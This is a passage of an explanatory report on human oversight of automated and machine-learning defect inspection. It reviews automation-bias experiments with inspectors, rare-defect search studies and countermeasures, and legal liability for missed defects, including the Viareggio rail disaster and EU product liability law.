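Congress may settle the matter first. In May, the House Transportation Committee (2026) published text that would write visual and automated track inspection requirements into law. The World Socialist Web Site reported that the amendment would keep human inspections at twice a week.

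The waiver lasts five years, but the FRA will consider after the first year whether to allow further reductions. Derailments alone will be weak evidence by then. If a group of lines normally has four track-caused derailments a year, chance would produce eight or more in about one year in twenty, so even a doubling of the risk could be hard to recognise. The AAR also promised earlier repairs, fewer injuries to inspectors and more efficient operations. The FRA said it needs data to confirm these benefits, but let each railroad decide whether to collect any.

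## Experiments on inspectors who are shown an automated result

The US rail waiver, the airlines' drone inspections and EASA's thermal-camera example all rely on a person to review the results. EASA warns, however, that inspectors who trust software may check less thoroughly. Psychologists have studied this behaviour since the 1990s, mostly by watching students supervise simulated control systems, and few have studied people who look for defects.

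### Complacency, automation bias, misuse and disuse

Suppose software has read the eddy-current traces from a row of fastener holes. It correctly marked a crack at hole 3, missed a crack at hole 7, and marked a harmless scratch at hole 9.

Complacency means monitoring an automated system too little. An inspector who never opens the trace for hole 7 because the software cleared it is complacent. Automation bias means following an automated result without checking it enough, even when the result is wrong. At hole 9, a biased inspector might report a crack without opening the trace, or might open it, notice that it looks like a scratch, and still report a crack because the software flagged one.

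Misuse and disuse describe the inspector's decision, whatever its cause. Accepting the software's error at hole 7 or hole 9 is misuse, and rejecting its correct mark at hole 3 is disuse.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe another kind of bias that is harder to spot, in which people look at the right information but don't take it in. If an inspector did this with hole 7, the log of opened traces would look the same as if they had checked the hole properly.

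Failing to look at the other evidence seems to be the more common problem. In earlier experiments that Manzey and colleagues review, an automated aid diagnosed faults in a simulated life-support system. When the diagnosis was wrong, between 21% and 75% of participants followed it. Most of those who followed it had not checked enough of the other readings to test it. Of the participants who had, only a minority followed the wrong diagnosis.

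To show that an aid causes errors, researchers need a comparison group that works without one. Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, describes a flight simulation by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which unaided people had a detection rate of 97%, compared with 59% for people whose aid sometimes failed.

### Trainees who checked a report from "software"

Bertović, a psychologist, ran the closest equivalent in NDT at Germany's federal materials institute. Seventy trainee inspectors checked eddy-current images of welds from canisters designed for spent nuclear fuel. Each trainee received seven images, containing 36 indications of real defects in total, and a report they were told came from detection software. Bertović had actually written the report and planted seven errors in it. After half an hour of practice, the trainees had to check that the report included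 every indication and gave its size correctly. Two apparently misunderstood the task, which left 68 for the analysis.

| Planted error | Number planted | Accepted by the average trainee |
|---|---|---|
| Missed indication | 3 | 1.75 (58%) |
| Wrong size | 2 | 0.97 (49%) |
| False call | 2 | 1.07 (54%) |

The average trainee accepted 3.8 of the seven errors, and nobody caught them all.

The procedure called for trainees to verify every indication, but screen recordings of 44 trainees show that only 57% zoomed in on all 36 indications and only 39% measured them all. Trainees who accepted two or three of the missed indications had zoomed in much less often than the others. This link is partly an artifact of the measure, because someone who never notices an indication has no reason to zoom in on it. But trainees who accepted more of the false calls and wrong sizes also zoomed in less, even though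 the report marked those locations.

Half the trainees had read that the software was "almost always correct" and the other half that it was "not always correct". The wording did not measurably affect how they rated the software afterwards. Bertović suspects that they judged it by what they saw, since everyone had encountered a planted error by the tenth indication. Trainees who caught their first error early accepted an average of 2.9 of the seven errors, compared with 4.1 for those who caught it later. Catching an error early may have lowered their trust, but anyone who catches more errors will also tend to catch the first one sooner.

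The trainees also made the sizes in the report less accurate, and about 71% of them changed at least one correct size. They raised the number of reported indications from 33 of the 36 to about 34, but the share with the correct size fell from 94% to 86%. Changing correct sizes counts as disuse, though it may have had little to do with distrust. Bertović thinks many trainees misapplied the measuring rule or mishandled the accompanying spreadsheet.

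The experiment's main limitation is that no group worked without the report, so nobody knows how many of the three missed indications the trainees would have overlooked anyway. In a companion experiment, similar participants who searched ultrasonic images by themselves missed about one indication in 37. This suggests that the report influenced the trainees, although the two experiments used different images.

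The participants were also trainees, who had some NDT experience but had never evaluated such data. Qualified inspectors would probably recognise more of the errors, but experience may not protect them fully. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

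Other features of Bertović's experiment may have made the trainees more careful than inspectors would be. The report was wrong about seven of 38 items, far more than a plant would tolerate from a qualified tool. Bertović cites work by Oakley, Mouloua and Hancock in which people caught fewer of an automated system's failures as its reliability rose from 35% to 95%. A real program with a bad sensitivity setting would also tend to repeat one kind of error. If it only missed defects, the inspector would see no obvious false calls to make them suspicious. The trainees' anonymity may have had the opposite effect, making them less careful than an inspector who has to sign the result.

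### Effort when a second inspector will check

Bertović tested for social loafing, which is reduced effort in a shared task, and for social compensation, which is extra effort to make up for a weak partner.

In the companion experiment, 29 people, mostly trainees, read the same 20 ultrasonic images twice, once believing they were working alone and once believing a partner would do the task after them. Their results were the same both times, with about one missed indication, five or six wrong sizes and no false calls.

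Bertović then gave 55 people a report that contained 13 errors and supposedly came from another inspector. Telling some of them that this inspector had long experience made no difference. Both groups found more indications than the report listed and removed most of its false calls, but they left as many sizing errors as the report had contained.

Neither experiment found any loafing, but it had little chance to appear in either. The people who did the task twice may have approached it the same way both times, and with only one miss in 37 there was little room for a measurable decline. In the other experiment, the supposed colleague got about a third of the task wrong, partly because Bertović had accidentally included four more errors than planned. Most participants who rated one performance above the other rated their own higher. They would have less reason to look hard if the colleague rarely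 made mistakes.

Bertović reviews several experiments, mostly on students, that did find loafing. Manzey, Boehme and Schöbel found that people who shared the job of monitoring an automated system checked it less and were more likely to miss an unexpected failure. In a study by Conte and Jacobs, people checked transcripts with a partner that could be a computer, and they made more errors when they believed the partner was reliable. Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were no better than individuals at catching problems that an aid had not flagged.

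Loafing among qualified inspectors is therefore plausible, but Bertović's results don't demonstrate it. A more basic problem is that some second checks can't catch a defect missing from the first inspector's report, because nobody inspects the component again. Specialists from outside the nuclear industry told Bertović that the "four-eyes principle" often means a supervisor reading the report sheet.

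### Inspectors who work with machine learning

Few studies from 2025 or 2026 test qualified inspectors with a machine-learning aid, in NDT or in factories. In *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection*, Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026) had five inspectors read each simulated X-ray image twice, in random order, to include human variation in the POD curve. The inspectors apparently had no software aid. Repeating this design with a detector's marks on half of the images would measure how the aid affects the number of defects missed at each size.

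*AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) reports that, in a trial at a kitchen hood factory, operators looked at the part 82% less often after an AI inspection cell was installed. The paper interprets this as a lower visual workload, but operators would also look less if they had become complacent. To distinguish between these explanations, the factory would have to compare how many defects operators let through with and without the cell.

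Bertović (2025), in *Human Factors in Non Destructive Testing*, still lists trust, the division of work between people and AI, and loss of skill among the field's major challenges.

Two slightly older experiments address the question more directly. *Autonomous Drone Assisted Aircraft Inspections* (Mighty, 2023), a thesis written with Boeing, compared four experienced professionals on one aircraft. One inspected the aircraft in the usual way and found 13 of 23 known discrepancies. Another studied drone photographs and found 21. The other two studied the photographs with a grid overlaid by software, which used yellow and red squares and a percentage to show its confidence level for a defect.

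The software made eight false calls and missed seven discrepancies. Of the two inspectors who used it, one rejected three of the false calls and caught two of the missed discrepancies, and the other rejected one and caught three. They told Mighty that they had been unsure about some of the marks but assumed that the software had found something. Two people are too few to establish a miss rate, and neither had used such software before. Still, they failed to catch five and four of the discrepancies the software missed, while the person with plain photographs missed two discrepancies in total.

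A larger experiment found the opposite problem. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked 48 experienced workers at a Siemens factory to judge photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective. Every worker saw the software's score for each board, and a score under 90 meant the software suspected a defect. Some also saw a heatmap highlighting the suspicious area. Workers with only the score found 82.0% of the defective boards, fewer than the 92.9% the software found alone. Those with heatmaps found 93.0%.

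The software had flagged most of the defective boards that workers approved. The published percentages are consistent with 22 workers seeing only the score and the software making five errors, two of them misses. Those 22 workers approved about 111 defective boards in total but failed to overrule the software's errors only 15 times, so they must have approved at least 96 boards that the software had correctly flagged, or about 17% of the flagged defective boards they saw. The same calculation for the heatmap group gives about 7%.

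A low score does not show which component is wrong. Workers spent about five seconds on each board, and some who could not see a fault in that time may have relied on what they saw instead of the score. The experiment had no group without software, and it provides little evidence about complacency because the software had only two misses. It shows that experienced workers can reject good advice often enough to perform worse than the software alone.

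### Rare defects

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% as the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts that share well below 1% in cancer screening and airport baggage checks.

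Good software makes defects even rarer among the items it leaves unmarked. Suppose ten of 10,000 fastener holes are cracked and the software marks nine of them. An inspector who searches the unmarked holes is looking for one crack in nearly 10,000 holes, instead of one in 1,000. Most inspectors would do many such searches without finding anything, and could reasonably conclude that searching is pointless.

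When targets are rare, people doing ordinary visual search spend less time on each image and miss more of the targets. *No stone unturned* found that people who had to rotate virtual cubes to find a letter also missed rare targets more often, but they did not search for less time, so giving up too soon may not be the whole explanation. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 members of the public and attributed the misses to wandering attention. If inspectors miss defects for the same reason, a minimum viewing time for each image would not solve the problem.

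The inspection experiments barely test this effect. Bertović's trainees were given seven images containing 36 defects, and 14% of the Siemens boards were defective. Inspectors on a normal shift see far fewer defects, so their miss rates could be higher.

### When a poor check is still worth having

Take the earlier example of software that misses 10% of defects and a person who alone misses 20%, with independent errors. Together they miss 2% if the person searches all the unmarked areas. If the person instead accepts 80% of the software's clear results without looking, the share missed is

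0.10 × (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20) = 0.084

or 8.4%. The 0.80 covers missed defects in areas that the person never looks at, and the 0.20 × 0.20 covers those in areas that the person searches without success. Skipping most of the checks has more than quadrupled the misses.

Yet 8.4% is less than half of the 20% that the person would miss alone, so defenders of AI inspection can fairly argue that an imperfectly checked aid may be safer than no aid. As long as the software misses fewer defects than the person does, the pair will miss fewer than the person alone, however little the person checks. If the software missed 30%, the pair would miss fewer defects than the person alone only if the person skipped less than about 58% of the checks.

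The argument also depends on the person never rejecting a correct mark. The software in the example marks 90% of the defects, so if the person dismissed one marked defect in eight, another 11.25% of all defects would be missed. The total missed would then be almost 20%, and the benefit of the software would be gone. The Siemens workers who saw only a score dismissed a larger share than that.

The comparison also has to hold for each dangerous type and size of defect, and at a similar false-call rate. Blind spots shared by the inspector and the software would add to the misses, and the 20% figure will change if inspectors lose skill because they seldom search.

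### Countermeasures

Mighty recommends that inspectors mark each raw image before they see the software's result, then revise their findings if they wish. Mighty did not test this, but *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites laboratory research in which people relied less on AI when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. However, *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a finding by Buçinca and colleagues that users rate interfaces with such steps lower than those that let them act quickly.

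In inspection, assessing a part before seeing the software's result also loses most of the time saving, and an inspector who knows that the software will follow could still make less effort. Revising the assessment after seeing the result carries risks too. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), experts who scored sleep recordings with AI help typically did no better than the AI alone at identifying individual events, and some accepted its false positives. The paper still favours using AI as a quality-control step, partly because the experts' total counts were often more accurate than the AI's.

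Planting test defects makes targets less rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, mixed known targets into a search for rare letters and told people afterwards whether they had been right. People then missed fewer of the real targets, but the benefit depended on how often the planted targets were of the same kind. People had learned to look for the features of the planted targets, and eye tracking showed that they had not become more thorough. An airline that planted only lightning marks might therefore do little to help inspectors detect cracks.

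Some of the planted defects must also be ones that the software leaves unmarked, or inspectors can score perfectly by accepting its marks.

In the monitoring experiment by Manzey, Boehme and Schöbel, people loafed less when they expected feedback on their individual performance. But observation can also distort the result. Bertović describes a study by Gaal and colleagues in which highly experienced inspectors spent hours on an area they would normally have finished much sooner, because they feared their superiors would judge them. They went back to their usual behaviour once the researchers promised anonymity. Planting defects unannounced in ordinary work should therefore measure performance more realistically than an announced test.

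The evidence for showing uncertainty is weaker. Mighty's inspectors saw the software's confidence as a percentage and still accepted most of its false calls. The display also left out every score under 50%, so a defect scored at 45% looked the same as sound skin. Inspectors would have learned more from a warning that the software could not judge an area well because of something like dirt or an unfamiliar paint scheme, both of which caused false calls in Mighty's test.

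Heatmaps helped the Siemens workers, but Senoner and colleagues had mixed results when they repeated the experiment with 113 radiologists. Heatmaps made the radiologists less likely to overrule the software when it was right, but the radiologists found 90.4% of the X-rays that showed lung lesions whether or not they had heatmaps. They also overruled slightly fewer of the software's errors with heatmaps (51%) than without (58%). *Trusting the Tool* offers a possible reason from other research, which is that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone, and can otherwise increase it. A missing component on a circuit board is probably easier to confirm than a faint shadow on a lung.

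The interface can also discourage people from correcting the software. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested emissions figures from company reports. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. An inspection program would create the same incentive if users could accept a "no defect" result with one click but had to fill in a form to add a defect.

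Among measures against complacency, training that exposes people to the aid's failures has the most direct support. In the life-support experiments, people who had never seen the aid fail were more inclined to accept its diagnoses unchecked. Bertović notes that warning people about errors has not worked well enough, while experiencing failures in training has made them check more. However, they may then distrust the aid too much. In one of the military target-detection experiments that Bertović cites, between 67% and 84% of participants underused an aid after seeing it fail. Trainees should therefore practise on a realistic mixture of correct and incorrect results, including misses. Mighty's two inspectors had no such training and were unfamiliar with the idea of a false positive.

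## Who answers in law for a missed defect

An inspector who overlooks a defect may have to answer for it in court years later, whether or not the inspection used software. The Viareggio rail disaster, which involved no machine learning, shows how far up an organisation that responsibility can reach. On the night of 29 June 2009, a freight train carrying liquefied petroleum gas was passing through Viareggio, in Tuscany, when an axle on the first tank wagon broke. Five wagons overturned and the first tank tore open. The gas exploded about three minutes after the derailment, killing 32 people.

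### What the inspection should have found

The axle was made in 1974. Jungenthal, a Hanover workshop controlled by the wagon's owner, GATX, passed it in November 2008 after testing it with ultrasound and magnetic inspection. The Italian workshop Cima Riparazioni then fitted it to the tank wagon, which ran about 22,500 km before the axle broke.

The Direzione Generale per le Investigazioni ferroviarie, Italy's rail accident investigator, reported in March 2012 that a fatigue crack had grown from a corrosion pit over some 10 to 20 years. It estimated that the crack was 10 to 12 mm deep when the axle reached Jungenthal. It concluded that ultrasound would certainly have found the crack, reasoning that the method always detects flaws of 5 to 8 mm. Court-appointed experts put the depth at 11 mm and also considered the crack detectable, according to Blitz Quotidiano.

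A careful inspector could plausibly have missed this crack, so the miss alone does not prove negligence. The worst inspector in the PISC III trials missed a third of cracks about this deep, although the test pieces were a different shape from an axle.

The evidence about how the workshop worked is more damaging. Pellegrino (2018), in *Il Tribunale di Lucca si pronuncia sul disastro ferroviario di Viareggio*, reports the prosecution experts' argument that the maintenance manual called for at least 30 minutes of ultrasonic inspection per axle, plus 16 to 20 minutes to calibrate the instrument, but Jungenthal's documents allowed no more than 12 minutes. Leaving calibration aside, an inspector could examine 16 axles in eight hours at the manual's pace or 40 at the workshop's. Defence experts replied that ultrasound could not have shown a crack only about ten millimetres deep.

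The instrument, built in 1985, could not record its signals, so nobody could check the inspection afterwards. The only record was a cross on a maintenance form. Laboratory tests showed that the instrument was fit for the job, and the technicians held the required qualifications. But the investigators noted that under existing procedures nobody could discover a technician's error before the axle failed. They recommended saving all test data, checking samples of inspectors' work and scrapping axles with untraceable histories.

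### From the workshop to the chief executive

Prosecutors charged 33 people, and a court in Lucca convicted 23 of them in January 2017, Blitz Quotidiano reported. The train driver was not at fault. The industry's standard contract made the wagon's keeper responsible for maintaining it, but the judges did not let the railway companies rely on that alone. They held that the train operator should have obtained the maintenance records and checked that the work was adequate. They also blamed the managers of RFI, the company that runs the tracks, for poor infrastructure and risk prevention.

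RFI's responsibility depended on what had torn the tank open. The trial court accepted the prosecution's view that it was a metal marker stake beside the track, which RFI could have replaced with something safer. The railway companies blamed part of a set of points, and the court-appointed experts had found that part's shape fully compatible with the tear.

The table combines the failures that the trial court and the investigators described with the sentences after a third round of appeal. The sentences come from L'Unione Sarda's *Viareggio massacre*.

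| Role | Failure identified | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Worker, technician and senior manager at Jungenthal | Inadequate checks on the axle | About 4 years 5 months to 4 years 8 months |
| Two managers at Cima Riparazioni | No measurement sheets for the replacement axles in the records investigators received | About 2 years 11 months |
| Former head of the railway's chemical freight division | Operator did not verify the owner's maintenance | 4 years |
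| Former chief executive of RFI | Poor infrastructure and risk prevention | About 4 years 3 months |
| Mauro Moretti, former chief executive of RFI and then of its parent, Ferrovie dello Stato | Poor infrastructure and risk prevention | 5 years |

The appeals took more than nine years. In January 2021 Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, ruled out a breach of workplace-safety rules as an aggravating factor. Without that factor, the time limit for manslaughter had passed, so the court quashed those convictions, according to ANSA's *Viareggio manslaughter convictions quashed* (2021). The court also annulled the corporate convictions of two GATX companies and Jungenthal, the law firm Pirola Pennuto Zei (2021) explains, because the provision used against them covers deaths and serious injuries caused by breaches of workplace-safety law. Individual employees remained on trial for causing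 a rail disaster through negligence.

In January 2024 the court left the defendants' criminal liability in place and, for twelve of them, reopened only the size of a sentence reduction (Corte di Cassazione, *Comunicato stampa*, 2024). The former head of Trenitalia, the train operator, whose sentence was not reopened, went to prison for four years and two months, according to Trasporti-Italia's *Strage di Viareggio*. On 25 June 2026 the court dismissed the last appeals, which made the convictions of Moretti and ten others final (Il Sole 24 Ore, *Viareggio massacre*, 2026). Its written reasons, which followed in September, attribute the disaster to all the defendants, each with a different causal contribution and degree of fault, according to NoiTV's *Strage Viareggio, depositate le motivazioni* (2026).

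Sky TG24's *Strage Viareggio, condanne definitive* (2026) reports that Moretti called the ruling a very dangerous precedent for managers. His lawyer maintains that he was not responsible. But if courts never examined managers' decisions, the inspector would answer for a pace of work that somebody else had set.

In another Italian case, a train derailed at Pioltello, near Milan, in 2018. Ferrovie.it reports that the court convicted only the head of the local maintenance unit, for underestimating a known risk that a worn rail joint would break.

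### How aviation divides responsibility

Aviation rules give each party its own duty. The inspector must follow the written instruction and judge the indications competently. Certifying staff must verify the work before they sign. The maintenance organisation must provide trained people, suitable tools, enough time and workable procedures.

Section 121.363 of the American rules makes the airline primarily responsible for the airworthiness of its aircraft, even if it contracts out the maintenance. European rules likewise make the airline responsible for managing its aircraft's continuing airworthiness.

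The manufacturer has to supply instructions that keep the aircraft airworthy. If the instructions specify a method that cannot find the crack, or too long an interval between inspections, the part may fail even if everybody in the hangar does the job correctly. This may have been the problem with the blade on the Japan Airlines 777. An airline can cite the manufacturer's manual in its defence if it used inspection software because the manual lists it. If the airline instead made its own case to the regulator for using the software, it has to defend the evidence it submitted.

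### Licence, damages and prison

The same missed defect can lead to three kinds of proceeding, and a person can be cleared in one and lose in another.

Regulators act against licences and approvals to protect future flights. In Europe, a national authority can suspend or revoke a maintenance engineer's licence for negligent maintenance, or for signing a release without verifying that the work was done. NDT inspectors, by contrast, hold certification from their employer, which can withdraw it. If an inspector has no aircraft licence, the authority has none to revoke, but the inspector may still lose the job.

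Civil courts decide who pays compensation. The Montreal Convention, which covers most international flights, requires the airline to pay proven damages for injuries or deaths in accidents, without proof of fault, up to 151,880 special drawing rights (a unit based on a basket of currencies) per passenger. Above that amount, the airline can avoid paying if it proves that neither it nor its agents were negligent, or that a third party was solely to blame. An airline that has paid can try to recover the money from the workshop or the software vendor.

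Countries set different thresholds for criminal punishment. Italy punishes people whose negligence causes a rail disaster. American prosecutors usually need to prove gross negligence, a knowing lie, or something else worse than an ordinary mistake.

Criminal and civil liability for the same accident can differ, as they did after the Concorde crash of July 2000. A French court convicted Continental Airlines and one of its mechanics over a metal strip that had fallen from a Continental aircraft onto the runway and burst one of Concorde's tyres. In 2012 an appeal court cleared both of criminal responsibility but still held the airline liable for damages.

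American rules also separate honest error from deliberate falsification. Section 43.12 of the federal aviation rules forbids any "fraudulent or intentionally false entry" in a required maintenance record, and the FAA can suspend or revoke a certificate for making one. To prove that an entry was intentionally false, the FAA must show that the statement was false and material, and that the person knew it was false.

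An inspector who examines a fastener hole, misses a crack and records no finding has made a mistake but has not falsified the record. Careless work can still break the performance rules in section 43.13. Recording no finding without examining the hole is falsification, even if the hole is sound.

Software makes it easier to sign for checks that were not done. In Bertović's experiment, the procedure called for trainees to verify every indication in the software's report, but only 57% of those whose screens were recorded zoomed in on them all. In a hangar, an inspector could face a falsification case for knowingly skipping some images and signing for the whole task, but not for opening every image and trusting the software too much. The regulator might still find that excessive trust careless.

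### Protection for people who report mistakes

Fear of punishment gives people a reason to hide errors that others could learn from. Aviation addresses this through just culture, which Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 defines as a culture in which people are not punished for decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated.

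The regulation requires licensed engineers and others to report certain safety occurrences, normally within 72 hours. Employers may not penalise staff on the basis of a report, and authorities must not start proceedings over an unintentional breach that they learned of only through a report. These protections do not cover wilful misconduct, or serious disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound failure of professional care. National criminal law can also override the limit on state proceedings, so a reported breach may still lead to prosecution.

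The United States has a comparable arrangement. People can report to a system run by NASA, which removes their names, and the FAA may not use the reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of an unintentional violation some other way, it can waive the penalty for someone who reported the violation within ten days and meets certain other conditions.

This protection is useful for inspection software only if people report more than confirmed misses. Inspectors seldom know at the time that they have missed a defect, but they do know when they have accepted a batch of clear results without opening them, or nearly overlooked a crack because the software had not marked it. Reporting these events could reveal over-reliance on the software before a part fails. However, the software may also log how long each image stayed on the screen, and a rule that protects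 reports may not protect logs that investigators obtain separately. Employers would have to agree with staff in advance how they will use those logs.

Criminal proceedings can also delay safety investigations, as they did after the Viareggio explosion. The rail investigators, whose own mandate excluded questions of guilt, began work the next morning, but the authorities had seized the wreckage. The investigators had to wait until March 2011 for a judge to start the destructive tests they needed, so their recommendations on saving inspection data came almost three years after the accident.

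### When the software counts as a product

A new EU law, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, makes it easier for an injured person to claim against the maker of inspection software. It expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or online. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, which did not mention software, so lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product.

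The claimant must prove a defect, harm and a causal link between them, but not that the vendor was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This test is hard to apply to a detection tool, because every such tool misses some damage. If a trial has shown only a 90% chance of finding damage of a given size, one miss does not prove that the tool performed worse than promised. But when a product's purpose is to prevent harm, the directive requires courts to consider any failure to fulfil that purpose, which helps the claimant.

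Causation may be the harder part to prove. If an inspector working without the software would have missed the damage too, the vendor can argue that its tool changed nothing. A blind trial of inspectors with and without the tool would be useful evidence for either side.

The directive lets a court order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the vendor refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the vendor can rebut this. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Neural networks seem clearly complex enough for this to apply.

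Only individuals can claim, and mainly for death, injury or damage to private property. An airline that loses an aircraft must rely on its contract with the vendor or on national negligence law. A contract can limit what the vendor owes the airline, but not what it owes an injured passenger. The vendor also cannot reduce the passenger's claim because an inspector missed the same defect, though it may be able to recover part of the payment from the workshop.

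### A missed defect in a hypothetical hangar

Suppose a European workshop uses software to read thermal images of composite panels. The software reports no defect in an image of a wing flap in which two layers have separated. The inspector looks at the image and also finds none, and certifying staff sign the release. The flap then breaks up on an international flight, injuring a passenger. The software came onto the market after the directive's start date.

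| Party | Tool used within its approved limits | Tool used outside them | Unannounced update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector | Probably retraining, if the inspector followed the procedure | At risk if the inspector knew the limit or should have | Little basis for blame |
| Certifying staff | Little basis for blame if they verified that the task was done | At risk if the paperwork showed the misuse | Little basis for blame |
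| Workshop | Answers for training, time and checks | Usually the most exposed | At risk if it did not control updates |
| Airline | Pays the passenger first | Same | Same |
| Software vendor | Liable if the tool was defective | Possibly liable if the misuse was foreseeable | Most exposed |

In the first case everyone may have behaved reasonably. The airline still compensates the passenger, and the dispute is then over whether the software or the workshop's procedure was good enough. If the workshop allowed five seconds per image when the approval trial had allowed thirty, its managers would be in a similar position to Jungenthal's. The flap's manufacturer could also be liable if the flap was badly designed or its instructions specified an unsuitable inspection.

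In the second case, suppose the approval covered only carbon-fibre panels and the flap was glass fibre. The workshop did not follow its approved method, so the release is wrong even if the people who signed it believed it. An inspector who chose the wrong setting may share the blame, but a planner who assigned the tool to that flap would bear more of it. The vendor could also be liable, because the directive takes foreseeable use into account. A program that could have detected the wrong material, but returned a clear result without a warning, might be defective.

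In the third case, the vendor replaces the model overnight and the new version misses a kind of damage the old one found. The workshop is now using software that nobody has tested for this job, while the inspector and certifying staff see the same screen as the day before. The directive normally lets a manufacturer escape liability if the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market, but this defence fails if the defect came from an update under the manufacturer's control. The workshop should have blocked automatic updates or checked the version before each shift. American maintenance records need not name the version, so an investigator might be unable to establish which model read the image.

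Altering the model can also change who is liable. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it into use, can count as its manufacturer. In EASA's thermography example, the user trains the model. A workshop that did this without the vendor's involvement could take on a software maker's liability as well as its own. If it followed the vendor's training process, it could better argue that the vendor keeps that liability.

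### Does the signer protect passengers or the vendor?

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame often falls on the nearest human, even one who had little control over the system. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the companies behind it.

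Elish discusses the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators took much of the blame although a control-room light had misled them about whether a valve was closed. Elish also discusses Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions for which they had little practice. Elish objects that attention to the operators' and pilots' mistakes hides the decisions that put them in that position.

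The hangar in the third version of the hypothetical fits this description well, since investigators would find two signatures on the record and perhaps no trace of the update. Viareggio fits less well, because the worker at Jungenthal had direct control of the inspection and the courts also convicted people who had managed the workshop, owned the wagon and run the railway. But the case took 17 years to reach a final result, and the convictions of the companies that owned and inspected the axle did not stand.

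Defenders of the signature can reply that a named person with the power to refuse is a real safeguard. Managers under pressure to return an aircraft to service cannot declare the work done themselves; they need a signature from someone who has a licence or a job to lose. Without a signer, a doubtful result might pass through several departments with nobody obliged to stop it.

Certifying staff's power to refuse sign-off is most useful against problems they can see, such as an unfinished task, an open defect or a tool used on the wrong material. It is much less useful against a missed defect. If a qualified inspector gives them a clean report, they have no practical way to discover that both the inspector and the software overlooked a crack, and so no reason to refuse.

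For the inspector, the answer depends on working conditions. The inspector has real control if they see the original image, have time to study it, know which damage the software tends to miss, and can reject its result without a penalty. The workshop also has to show, by planting known defects, that inspectors catch a useful share of the software's misses. If the schedule assumes that inspectors will agree with the software, Elish's description is more accurate. A right to refuse gives them little control if using it means missing the day's target by more than half. At Jungenthal, an inspector who insisted on the manual's 30 minutes per axle would have finished 16 axles in eight hours, while the workshop's documents implied 40.

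## What other fields could copy

A hospital or a software company could borrow a safeguard from maintenance by giving the person who signs off enough time to refuse. The inspection cases use several other safeguards, which vary from case to case.

| Case | Software's job | Learns from data? | How validated | Who may overrule it | Who signs or vouches | What restores human inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
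| Fan blades, thermal imaging | Processes images and marks indications | None described | No formal qualification before the failures | Inspector | Inspector records the verdict | An inspector already judges every blade |
| Steam-generator tubes | Reports signals that meet written rules | Mostly no | Recorded flaws from a shared database, then from the plant | Resolution analysts | Qualified analyst approves the settings | No published limit |
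| Reactor head at Ringhals | Selects ultrasonic data for analysts | Yes | Blind trial of the model alone, then of analysts using it | Analyst | Qualified analysts report the result | No published limit |
| Engine borescopes | Selects or marks blade images | Yes | No published miss rate | Technician | Certifying staff | No published limit |
| Delta's drones | Captures photographs | Not in the approved use | Comparison with ordinary inspections | Maintenance team | Authorised maintenance staff | A person already reads every photograph |
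| Thermal camera (EASA's worked example) | Marks damage and its severity | Yes | Standard samples, as proposed | Inspector | Inspector signs off the inspection | The inspector already makes every decision |
| US track geometry | Measures the position of the rails | Not necessarily | Test programs, repeated runs and field checks | Qualified reviewer | Reviewer validates the data | More than 2.0 defects, or 0.1 serious ones, per 100 miles |

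In every case a person can overrule the software, but in practice they may only be able to dismiss what it flags. The rail reviewer can dismiss a reading outside the limits but has little chance of adding a defect that the system failed to measure. Analysts at Ringhals are in much the same position once they read only the flagged data.

The sectors differ most in how much evidence they expect for a new tool. ENIQ treats novelty as a reason to consider qualifying an inspection, along with the difficulty of the job and the consequences of doing it badly. Pratt & Whitney, by contrast, exempted its fan-blade inspection from formal training and certification because it was new. ENIQ also lets the effort vary, from a short statement based on existing evidence to open and blind trials on full-scale test pieces. A field with many low-risk uses could therefore adopt the procedure without running such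 trials for every use.

### Six rules

The cases support six rules, although no case, as published, follows them all.

1. Define the software's role before testing it. ENIQ requires this. GE's borescope tool doesn't clearly meet this rule, because the published accounts leave open whether technicians look at the images that the AI does not select. Roles can also drift, as at Ringhals once the analysts came to trust the model. That was defensible only because the model had already passed a blind trial on its own.

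2. Test the people and the software together on hidden known defects. Ringhals did this. ENIQ's advice on secrecy would suit other fields too: never reuse practice pieces in a blind trial, conceal identifying marks, supervise the whole trial and let no data leave the site. It also wants the time allowed to match the real inspection where that is relevant. EPRI's first-stage test of steam-generator software covers only the program, so it can't show what analysts do with the results.

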